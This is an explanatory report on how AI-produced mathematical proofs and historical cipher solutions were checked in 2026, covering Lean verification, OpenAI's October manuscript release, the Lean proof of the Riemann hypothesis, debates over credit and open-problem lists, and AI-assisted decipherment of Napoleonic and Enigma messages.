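A paper's written proof can be wrong even when the Lean proof that comes with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors and Lean accepted the result.

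They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they want referees to examine the paper as they would any other. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the impossible task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. That result covers every possible text, so we can't infer from it how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

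Lean does not test whether a theorem is important or new, and it accepts 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a famous new theorem. It can also accept a proof that nobody understands. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to Lean (2026), the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

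### The price of a formal proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives some idea of how much faster formal proofs can now be written. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days.

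Running the check can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at those 13 million lines, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary papers need much less. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own results.

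Some mathematicians already wait until Lean has checked a proof before they announce the result. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who works on fluid equations, announced three results in September with Lean proofs. He held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

AI's lead in mathematics began before formal proofs became quick to write, so such proofs can't explain all of it. In May, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture was still confirmed by nine mathematicians. Most fields also lack a library like Mathlib, which by Hales's count contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors. The AI models that now write Lean proofs quickly can cite all of these instead of starting from nothing.

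### OpenAI's release of 6 October

OpenAI's model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the company's 722 manuscripts dealt with 372 of them, or about 9%, according to company figures in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). According to Leech and colleagues, 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, were fully solved, and another 27% were solved in special cases. The full solutions therefore cover about 6% of the problems attempted. Fewer than half of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

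The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. Lean's kernel would catch a sign error in a formal proof, but none of the three manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

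If each of the 14 repairs made in the first few days concerned a single paper, the repairs and withdrawals together affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2%. This is only a lower bound on the error rate, because nobody could have read most of the papers that quickly. An error can also spread between papers, as this one did. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof about whether a procedure exists that can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so a referee who found no fault in the 62 pages would still have to check both.

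Five weeks after the release, Buzzard looked at the Lean code that came with 290 of the theorems. In about 38 cases, he found that the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard's impression was that the company had published before finishing some of the formal proofs.

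For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically compared the formal statements with the written ones or run the remaining tests he recommends. He had no reason to expect failures. The comparison is harder for some statements than for others. One of the release's most important theorems is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. According to Leech and colleagues, its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so a number theorist who knows Lean could check it in minutes. A statement that depends on thousands of lines of new definitions would take far longer.

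### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), he did this because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no referee could have read. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), after applying four tests that Buzzard had published eight days earlier.

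Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement is right. That was easy to answer here because the statement was already in Mathlib and specialists had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a journal paper, had described it more than a year before there was a proof. So the people who wrote the statement had no stake in this particular proof and had not written it to suit one.

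He then asks whether the code compiles. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled it, then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon did, and within a day dozens of people had.

A third question is whether the code proves the vetted statement or only something that looks like it. Seventeen million lines could easily contain a changed definition that makes a famous theorem trivial. A program called Comparator guards against this. According to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, the user supplies a file with the trusted statement and a list of the axioms that the proof may use. Comparator then compares the submitted theorem with that file. Checks with Comparator and a separate tool both showed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem exactly matched Mathlib's.

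Finally, Buzzard asks whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Volunteers ran the proof through the kernel and several independent checkers, including con-leche.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on the University of Waterloo's computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a 76,000-line version of the proof, about 220 times shorter than the original. It proves the same statements and passed checks by Comparator and six kernels, which took five hours.

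Understanding the proof has taken longer. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide to it in the style of ordinary number theory. The 265-page version of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so it still relies on the Lean code for the central inequality. Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had digested them, and ranked this one as the least digested, a proof that existed only in Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting its ideas will take years. Mathematicians can already use the theorem, but they usually also want an explanation of why it is true and methods they can use elsewhere.

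Torres describes a contrasting case from the same day, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aimed to prove the same hypothesis. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. So AI can also speed up ordinary reading, at least when there are errors to find. If a model finds none, that is weaker evidence, since it may have missed some.

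### Referees, Lean and test programs

For some problems a much simpler check is enough. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that at least five positive fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample by computer search, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this. When a single object settles a question, a short program can test that object regardless of how it was found.

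The research group Epoch AI uses this kind of check for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a list of unsolved problems for AI systems. The program can't measure a problem's significance, so Epoch AI relies on mathematicians, chiefly an editorial board, to sort the problems into tiers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that even the most impressive AI results have so far applied known techniques. The group hopes the list will show when a system invents new theory, but people will have to study a solution to know whether it did, even after the program accepts it.

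Many important results don't come as an object that a program can test. Counterexamples are the most likely to do so, and they made up about a fifth of OpenAI's October results. But some counterexamples can't be tested this way either. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for example, consists of an infinite family of arrangements of points, and counting the pairs of points one unit apart in any one of them would not prove the conjecture false.

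| | Referee | Lean | Test program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | An expert's time | Writing the formal proof and vetting any new definitions | Writing the program |
| Time to a verdict | Days to months | Five hours to a day for the Riemann hypothesis proofs | Often seconds |
| What may slip through | Gaps and wrong steps | A theorem that isn't the intended one; rarely, a kernel bug | An object that meets the test but not the intended question; a programming error |
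| What it can check | Any written argument | Any claim whose terms have formal definitions | A claim that one finite object settles |
| Judges novelty and importance | Yes, with mistakes | No | No |

Referees can check the widest range of proofs but make the most ordinary mistakes, as do authors checking their own work. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions from leading experts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after expert feedback the company thought at least five were likely correct, but that an answer it had been confident of was wrong.

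Open problems need a check that rejects nearly every wrong answer. Lean provides one for formal proofs, and it is now cheap enough to use on hundreds of results at a time. The remaining risk is mostly that the formal statement doesn't match the intended problem, so a person still has to read it. That is quick when Mathlib already has the definitions, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis, and slow when the definitions are new and run to thousands of lines.

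The papers themselves take more work to check. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result in the October release at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a referee needed one 40-hour week for each of the 722 manuscripts, reading them all once would take nearly 14 years of full-time work. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a commentator who found most of the papers, perhaps all, hard to read even for experts. The commentator added that Claude had produced a better-written version of one proof on request, and wondered why OpenAI hadn't asked for that itself.

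Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems site, has complained about long AI-written papers that nobody reads. If such a paper has no Lean proof, nobody knows whether to mark the problem as solved, and mathematicians who want to use the result must first check the proof themselves. A Lean proof of the main theorem removes that difficulty, but any new method in the paper will go unnoticed until someone reads it. OpenAI has promised better-written papers in future releases and has said it will fund workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study the major results.

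## An open problem list in algebraic combinatorics, and what lists leave out

Mathematicians keep many lists of open problems that are much less famous than Erdős's. The American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) posts lists from its workshops under more than 20 headings, from algebraic geometry to representation theory. Algebraic combinatorics, which uses algebra to study counting problems and counting to study algebra, has Open Problems in Algebraic Combinatorics (OPAC). The University of Minnesota hosted a conference of that name in 2022, and the mathematician Sam Hopkins maintains a blog where he and others post problems. In autumn 2026, Dave Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, used these problems to see how little a person now has to do to get an answer.

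### Three problems and a few prompts

In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) describes giving Claude links to the conference problems and the blog and asking which three problems were most suitable for Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, to attempt on its own. He then ran Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on OPAC-008, OPAC-009 and OPAC-012. In his opening prompt, he told the model to read the problem in a shared folder and look for a proof or a counterexample, writing code only as needed. The model could ask him about anything unclear. After that he mostly typed variations on "Keep going!", and he says nothing he typed had mathematical content.

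OPAC-009 gives an idea of the level of the problems. A sequence of positive numbers is log-concave if the square of each term minus the product of its two neighbours is never negative, as in 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Adding or multiplying these differences gives more expressions that are never negative. In *The Schur Cone and the Cone of Log Concavity*, White (2009) asked which of these expressions are basic, meaning that they are not sums of others. He conjectured a complete description, proved one direction and had partial results in the other. The question went up on the OPAC blog ten years later, under the title of his paper.

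Together, the two models produced an apparent solution to OPAC-009 in a couple of hours. They did the same for OPAC-012, which is about counting matrices whose entries come from a finite number system. They had difficulty with OPAC-008, a question about the geometry of spaces called Grassmannians, but their output included claims of some progress.

Anderson puts "solved" in quotation marks because he hadn't checked either solution carefully or had it verified in Lean. If a journal editor had asked, he might well have said both papers were worth sending to a referee. But a wrong proof can look that good too, as many did in Google's first run on the Erdős problems. Anderson used much stronger models, so the error rate from that run doesn't carry over, but neither solution is confirmed until somebody checks it. Two out of three also isn't a success rate for the whole OPAC list, because Claude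 had chosen the problems that looked most promising.

The experiment is better evidence of how little effort an attempt now takes. Anderson knows the subject well, but he compares his intellectual contribution to setting up the web pages that host the solutions. Anyone with a subscription could have done the same, and he expects that many people will.

### Sharing when proofs are cheap

The summary of Anderson's post describes an open problem list as "a bullseye painted on your field". Lists direct researchers' attention and give graduate students and postdocs problems to work on, and Anderson considers them a major part of how mathematicians reward each other. A student who spends a year on a listed problem learns the subject in the process. If a stranger gets the answer in an afternoon, the problem is no longer open and nobody has learned much from it.

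Terence Tao fears that mathematicians now have reason to keep promising directions to themselves. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog in September, Tao wrote that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it, and the original project may then never reach its full potential. The "dark forest" is an idea from science fiction, in which civilisations hide from one another because any that reveals itself will be destroyed. The Intrinsic Perspective's *culture becomes a dark forest* applied this idea to mathematicians after news that two of them were close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

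In *Open problems, open mathematics*, the mathematician Antonio Auffinger (2026) sees signs that mathematicians are already changing how they share their work. He reports that colleagues have told him they will no longer post papers on the server where mathematicians usually share them before publication. Trainees have rushed papers out for fear that others would quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work. He now tells his own students to be especially careful about sharing unfinished work.

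Mathematicians used to share half-formed ideas freely, and Auffinger suspects they could do so partly because proofs took so much effort to write. Turning even a full outline into a theorem took a long time, so there was little risk in sharing one. With a model that can fill in the details overnight, a competitor may need little more than the outline. Auffinger presents this as a worry about where the incentives lead, based so far on a handful of conversations.

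He also describes how geneticists changed similar incentives. In the 1990s, leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed on the Bermuda Principles, which called for laboratories to release DNA sequences publicly and quickly, within about a day for longer stretches, instead of holding them until publication. But a laboratory that released its data early could then lose credit to whoever analysed them first. The Fort Lauderdale agreement of 2003 tried to protect such laboratories by calling on users of the data to respect the producers' interest in publishing the first full analysis. It also gave funding agencies responsibilities.

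Auffinger doesn't know what the equivalent would be for mathematics. In genomics, a few large funders paid for most of the sequencing and could make early release a condition of their grants. Someone who posts a conjecture can't impose conditions on a hobbyist with a chatbot, let alone an AI company. But mathematicians do control how they credit each other. A department could count a well-chosen problem or a useful outline towards a job or promotion, even if a model later supplied the proof. That would give young researchers a reason to keep sharing, though it wouldn't stop others from using what they share.

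### Problems and theories

All this assumes that mathematics advances by solving listed problems. David Hilbert made the best-known case for this view in a 1900 lecture in Paris, whose printed version set out 23 problems. He argued that a branch of science stays alive as long as it has plenty of problems and that a shortage foreshadows its end. A good problem, he said, is easy to explain and hard to solve, but not so hard that it defeats every effort. One of his examples was Fermat's Last Theorem, which looks unimportant in itself but led Ernst Kummer to introduce ideal numbers, later a foundation of modern number theory. So even Hilbert valued a problem largely for what people had to invent to solve it.

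A century later, in his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Timothy Gowers distinguished problem-solvers, who want to understand mathematics so that they can solve more problems, from theory-builders, who solve problems to understand mathematics better. Gowers thought most mathematicians would agree with both aims but differ over which comes first. Erdős is the obvious example of a problem-solver, and Gowers used the geometer Michael Atiyah as his example of a theory-builder.

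Gowers works in combinatorics and wrote partly to defend it against theory-builders who saw only a collection of unrelated problems. He argued that combinatorics does have general ideas, but that they are rarely stated as theorems. For example, the easiest way to prove that an object with some property exists may be to choose an object at random and show that the probability of it having the property is above zero. Mathematicians learn principles like this by working through many problems. A count of solved problems doesn't include these principles, even in combinatorics, the field best suited to problem lists.

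William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, told a student online, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis quotes the exchange in his 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*. Thurston also asked whether even Fermat's Last Theorem really mattered, apart from the mathematics people had developed in response to it.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), Thurston recalled proving a series of major theorems in the 1970s about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they thought he was leaving little for others to prove, though he believed plenty of interesting work remained. He put much of the blame on papers that other people found hard to learn from, and in his later work on three-dimensional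 spaces he spent far more effort explaining how he thought. The episode is the closest human precedent for what Anderson fears, and it suggests that how a solver explains the work can matter as much as how many problems remain.

### Credit for definitions

David Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, argues that mathematicians have long credited theorems with what definitions achieved. His example is a preprint he wrote but never submitted to a journal, about algebraic structures called Garside categories. Once he had the right concepts, its main result, Theorem 0.5, was straightforward to state and took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the language to express it, especially what became Definitions 2.4 and 9.3.

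Bessis then used Definition 9.3 in another paper to settle a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. Roughly, the conjecture is that the loops one can draw in certain spaces determine their whole shape, up to stretching and bending. The proof permanently raised his standing among mathematicians. Yet he thinks the definitions were the better work, and he calls the David who proved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote them.

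Unlike the conjecture, Definition 9.3 could not have gone on a problem list, because nobody can ask for a concept before having some idea of it. Someone might have listed a vaguer task, such as finding a better framework for these groups, but readers might then have disagreed about whether Bessis's framework was the answer. So a field's problem list is a poor guide to its most valuable work if much of that work is finding concepts.

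Rewarding theorems worked well enough while a hard theorem usually required a new concept. A solved conjecture was good evidence that someone had had a new idea, and was much easier to judge than the idea itself. Bessis thinks AI breaks this link. The existing literature contains many solutions that nobody has put together, because one mathematician stated the problem and another, in a different area, developed the concept that solves it. He calls this store of unmade connections "the Overhang". A mathematician may read a few hundred papers in a career, whereas a language model can learn from nearly the whole literature.

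His example of the damage involves Maryna Viazovska's theorems on the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers had spent years formalising them in Lean when the startup Math Inc announced that its AI had finished the formalisation, in about 200,000 lines. The volunteers also wanted general definitions that others could reuse, which the company's code didn't provide. But Math Inc had taken the credit for being first, which left little reward for doing the slower work properly.

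Bessis also imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later. He didn't expect exactly this, but the proof that arrived in November was more than eight times as long. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) draws a similar conclusion about credit from the results since then. He writes that proving a hard theorem used to mostly settle whether the work was important, but that mathematicians will now have to argue openly about which questions matter. He tells them not to be embarrassed about changing their standards.

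### New methods from listed problems

People often find concepts by working on problems, which makes it hard to set the two against each other. Bessis himself quotes Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but says that nobody can find the right ones "by pure thought". Scholze looks for problems that can't be solved without a new concept. If he is right, a theory-builder needs good problems as much as a problem-solver does, though perhaps fewer of them.

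AI solutions to known problems have also contained new ideas, as with Erdős Problem 1196. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new kind of code (a way to encode information). In messages that her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, she also said that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

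Another paper in the release gives a faster way to multiply large numbers. The previous best method, which David Harvey of UNSW Sydney helped to find, takes on the order of n log n steps for n-digit numbers, and most experts thought that nobody could do better. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) found the improvement plausible, though he hadn't checked most of the details, and called the model's ideas brilliant. He concluded that AI can now do one part of mathematical research, solving hard problems, far better than any human.

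Roman Sauer's reaction, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), partly supports both sides. A favourite technique of Sauer's replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered about as far apart as they could be, and he called the solutions deeply creative. Bessis expected models to find this kind of connection. But if the technique works on two such different problems, mathematicians have also learned something about it.

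The strongest version of Bessis's argument, that AI solves problems only by recombining what people already know, looks overstated after October. His point about credit holds up better. Mathematicians still give much less credit for explaining than for proving, even though a new idea in an unreadable paper does them little good until somebody explains it.

### The Association for Human Mathematics

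Some mathematicians don't want AI companies to work on their problems. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which announced its founding in September, aims to protect mathematics and mathematicians from AI companies. According to the Association's *Members* page, members promise not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical texts. They can also promise not to use AI in their research at all. The group had 808 members in early October. By 21 October it had 1,008, of whom 654 had made the optional promise, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026).

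The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release the day after it came out. Its *Statements* (2026) contains the much-mocked sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". The group called the release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject.

Aaronson replied that mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve, even a company that people hate. He imagined G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. He saw no argument that leaving the problems alone would serve the public rather than some mathematicians' careers. And nobody could enforce a rule against working on them once anyone with a subscription can use a capable model. Aaronson does want mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better towards mathematics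 and on AI safety.

Anderson's experiment supports the point about enforcement, since he needed nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic except access to models they already sold. But Auffinger's worry supplies at least part of the public-interest argument that Aaronson found missing. If mathematicians stop telling each other what they are working on, everyone who relies on mathematics loses something. Auffinger still thinks AI will extend what mathematicians can discover, and he wants them to change how they give credit. He doesn't conclude that companies should stay away from open problems.

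The two sides also disagree about the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Hairer (2026), one of its nine members, says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and independent of OpenAI, though the group grew out of the company's response to an earlier protest. Aaronson says the October release followed the group's recommendation. The Association says OpenAI ignored the group's main request, that AI companies not test advanced problems on unreleased models. Both accounts could be right if the group opposed the testing but wanted the results published once they existed.

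### Lists that software compiles

Even if public lists expose a field, taking them down would probably do little good, because software can now build lists from published papers, as OpenConjecture and Left to Solve do. Conjectures are fairly easy to extract because mathematicians usually label them and state them in a sentence or two. Left to Solve is already about 47 times as large as Bloom's Erdős site, though few of its problems are in a form that a computer can check.

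These collections weaken the claim that people have to compile a list before AI can work through it. But people still have to state the questions, because the software extracts conjectures that mathematicians have already put in their papers. It would find much less to extract in a field where papers end with a vague call for further research. So the habit of stating exact questions may matter more than the lists themselves.

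Compiling a list this way also skips some of the work Bloom did by hand. An author may have settled a conjecture in a later paper, stated it wrongly, or included it only because the paper needed an ending. AI models could help check whether each problem is still open, since they have found many forgotten solutions to Erdős problems. Choosing which problems are worth solving is harder to delegate to them. Anderson let Claude choose three, but mathematicians had already judged every problem in the collection worth posting. Braverman is happy for AI to help explore and evaluate questions, but says it can't decide what matters to mathematicians.

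People usually learn to judge questions well by doing research. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* treats the expert knowledge that mathematicians gain from their work as essential for posing significant new questions. If models take over the problems on which students used to learn, future lists may be longer than today's, but fewer people may be able to tell which problems are worth working on.

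## Unsolved historical ciphers

People who study old ciphers have for years published lists of messages that nobody can read, and they can usually tell quickly whether someone has read one. Few historians keep such lists of open questions, and they have nothing like Lean to check answers. Breen puts codebreaking first among the kinds of historical problem that suit current models. In the autumn of 2026, people with little or no training in codebreaking used publicly available models to solve dozens of old messages.

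A cipher turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. The key is the secret setting that sender and receiver share, such as a table of which sign stands for which letter. Solving a cipher means recovering the plaintext, and usually the key, without being given either.

### The lists, and how fast they shrank

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps a list called "Unsolved Historical Ciphers" on his website, Cryptiana. Its entries have ranged from letters of the Emperor Charles V in the 1520s to a coded 1916 telegram of Sun Yat-sen's. Like Bloom with the Erdős problems, Tomokiyo does more than collect. When he added a 1657 letter from the French minister Michel Le Tellier to a general in Flanders, he transcribed its signs and warned that it might be too short to solve. He also updates entries, including one on a French ambassador to Denmark,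 whose cipher Sergey Ryabov reconstructed after finding a second letter with the solution written in its margin.

Tomokiyo told the news agency AFP in October that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, The Straits Times, 2026). He thought some of the hard ones that remained might go unsolved for years because a model has less related material to draw on. A fellow codebreaker had told him, "I feel useless," and Tomokiyo himself was excited but also unsettled by how easy it had looked.

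AFP gives no count of the entries, so no figure more exact than "most" is available. Nobody has published the number of failed attempts.

Tomokiyo's list is one of several collections of unsolved ciphers. Cryptologic Bytes' *Famous Unsolved Codes and Ciphers* (2013) describes a list by Elonka Dunin, sorted roughly by how much people had written about each cipher. The German site Scienceblogs.de has a list of 50, and Frode Weierud, a historian of cryptology, publishes unbroken German army messages on his site, Crypto Cellar Research. The ciphers in the best-documented AI solutions of 2026 came from several of these collections.

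| Message | Who solved it | What supports the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to General Marmont, 1809 | Carter Church with GPT-6 Astra | Church took it to Tomokiyo to verify |
| German radio message, 1918 | A blogger called prinz with GPT-6 Astra | The contents match naval records |
| German army Enigma message, 1941 | Carter Leffer with GPT-6 Astra | Weierud confirmed the key and plaintext |
| Cyphral Distich, 1653 | Geby Jaff with Claude Fable 5.1 | Disputed |

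The 1918 message was one of a set on the Scienceblogs list. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) explains that the German army's ADFGVX system used a keyword to fill a six-by-six table, then wrote each letter as a pair of letters giving its row and column. The word "PRINZ" might become FX GD DX FV VD. Some of the keys were already known. *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the model used a historical keyword, then found 1918 records of the naval movement described in the message. The records are a useful check because they played no part in the cipher.

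### Why readable text confirms a key

Most solutions don't need outside records. Anyone with a proposed key can apply it to the ciphertext and see whether the result makes sense. If the message is long enough, a wrong key almost never produces readable text. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a formula for how long is long enough, a length he called the unicity distance:

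unicity distance = key entropy / redundancy per letter

If all keys are equally likely, a cipher's key entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible keys, in bits. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always stands for the same other letter. The number of ways to pair up the letters is 26! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 26), or about 4 × 10²⁶, so the key entropy is log₂(26!), or about 88 bits.

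Redundancy measures how predictable a language is. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂(26), or about 4.7, bits. English letters carry only about 1.5 bits each, because a reader can often guess the next one. The difference, about 3.2 bits, is the redundancy per letter, so a random string of n letters has only about a 1 in 2^(3.2n) chance of reading as English.

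So the expected number of wrong keys that produce readable text is about

2^(88 − 3.2n)

The expected number of misleading keys falls below one when n reaches 88/3.2, or about 28 letters. At 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key among the 4 × 10²⁶ gives readable English is about one in a trillion. At 20 letters, the formula gives about 20 million misleading keys, although many of these differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain and so produce the same text. These figures are approximate because short passages are less predictable than long ones.

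If a message is long enough, a wrong key will almost never produce readable text, so solvers can check a key by reading the result. Finding the key is a separate problem. A computer testing a billion substitution keys a second would need almost 13 billion years to try them all, so solvers use shortcuts such as counting how often each sign appears.

The check works only if the key produces the text mechanically. A language model can write a plausible eighteenth-century letter without a key, and that letter could easily fool someone who saw nothing else. Jim Sanborn, who made the Kryptos sculpture at CIA headquarters, received tens of thousands of proposed solutions to its last 97 letters. Meaningless AI output added to the number, and he began charging $50 per submission to reduce it. If a solver supplies a method and a key, a short program can repeat the decipherment, so nobody has to read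 the submissions that fail.

### The letter to Marmont

On 16 March 1809, with Austria preparing for war, Napoleon told Eugène de Beauharnais, his viceroy in Italy, to let General Auguste de Marmont know where the main French and allied forces were. Marmont commanded troops in Dalmatia and risked being cut off. Napoleon wanted the message written in cipher and carried by a reliable officer.

Ammon News' *AI decodes 217-year-old Napoleonic letter in 6 hours* (2026) says that several researchers had tried to decipher the letter, but none had published a full solution. Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, told AFP that historians have more important problems to work on, so they often leave ciphers like this alone. Many obscure Erdős problems had stayed open for a similar reason.

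Church gave GPT-6 Astra one blurry scan of the cipher from a 1969 French army journal. The model cut the image into rows, decided which of 175 hand-drawn marks were the same sign, and then worked on the cipher by writing code and consulting historical records. This took about six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) notes that transcribing such marks and breaking the code are normally jobs for different specialists.

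The letter uses homophonic substitution, in which a common letter of the alphabet has several signs so that none of them stands out. This enlarges the key and lengthens the unicity distance. In the extreme case where all 175 marks were different signs and each could stand for any letter of the alphabet, the key would hold about 820 bits, and a solver would need about 257 signs of text before a readable result was good evidence that the key was right. The letter has two dozen lines, so it would reach that length with 11 signs a line.

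The plaintext gives the positions of Bavarian, Polish and French troops, as Napoleon had ordered. This match supports the solution, but it isn't fully independent evidence because the model had consulted historical records while working. The length of the text is stronger evidence. Church needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period, but he still took the result to Tomokiyo, who knew the ciphers and the earlier attempts to solve them.

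### The Enigma message of July 1941

On 10 July 1941 a German army radio station sent an 82-letter message that begins with the group MVUEH. Codebreakers had been trying to read it since 2005. *Breaking German Army Ciphers*, by Sullivan and Weierud, describes an attack on a large number of surviving messages from 1941 and 1945 using only the ciphertexts, but this one had remained unsolved.

An Enigma machine passes an electric current from each key through a plugboard and three wheels to a lamp, which shows the enciphered letter. At least one wheel moves at every keypress, so the same letter can come out differently each time. To read a message, the receiver needs the same wheels in the same order, with the same ring settings, plug connections and starting position as the sender.

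*MVUEH*, Leffer's online case study of the 2026 solution, puts the number of possible daily settings at about 159 quintillion, or about 67 bits, which is fewer than for simple substitution. If German is about as redundant as English, the unicity distance is about 21 letters. The message is almost four times that long, so a correct solution would be easy to recognise.

Finding the key was much harder. A program working only from the ciphertext usually starts with partly wrong settings and keeps changes that make the output look slightly more like German. With so few letters, a nearly correct setting may score no better than a bad one, which is why the case study calls the scoring fragile. It also reports that two surviving copies of the ciphertext disagreed in places, and that one wrong letter could make a promising key look wrong.

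Weierud's site already contained a good deal of useful information. *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* (Sullivan, Ostwald and Weierud, 2026) listed the message as number 172 and noted that it probably used a different key from that day's other messages. CryptoCellar's *German Army Enigma Keys* gave the usual key for 10 July and the settings for number 173, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017.

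According to *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026), Leffer asked GPT-6 Astra only to see whether it could break any of the site's unbroken messages. The model picked number 172 as the most promising and soon suspected that its plaintext was related to that of number 173. After trying many approaches, it settled on a crib, a phrase that a codebreaker guesses is in the message. The crib was ROSENOWROSENOW, a place name that the sender had repeated. The model wrote an Enigma simulator and a software version of the Bombe, the British wartime machine that searched for settings consistent with a crib.

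The search produced a readable message in which the sender asks for a route of march, gives Rosenow as the location and requests an immediate reply by radio. The plaintext is almost identical to that of number 173, though the operator left a letter out of *Bitte* ("please"). But the key was entirely different, including the order of the wheels. The left-hand wheel also moved at the 72nd letter, which is rare and makes a message harder to break.

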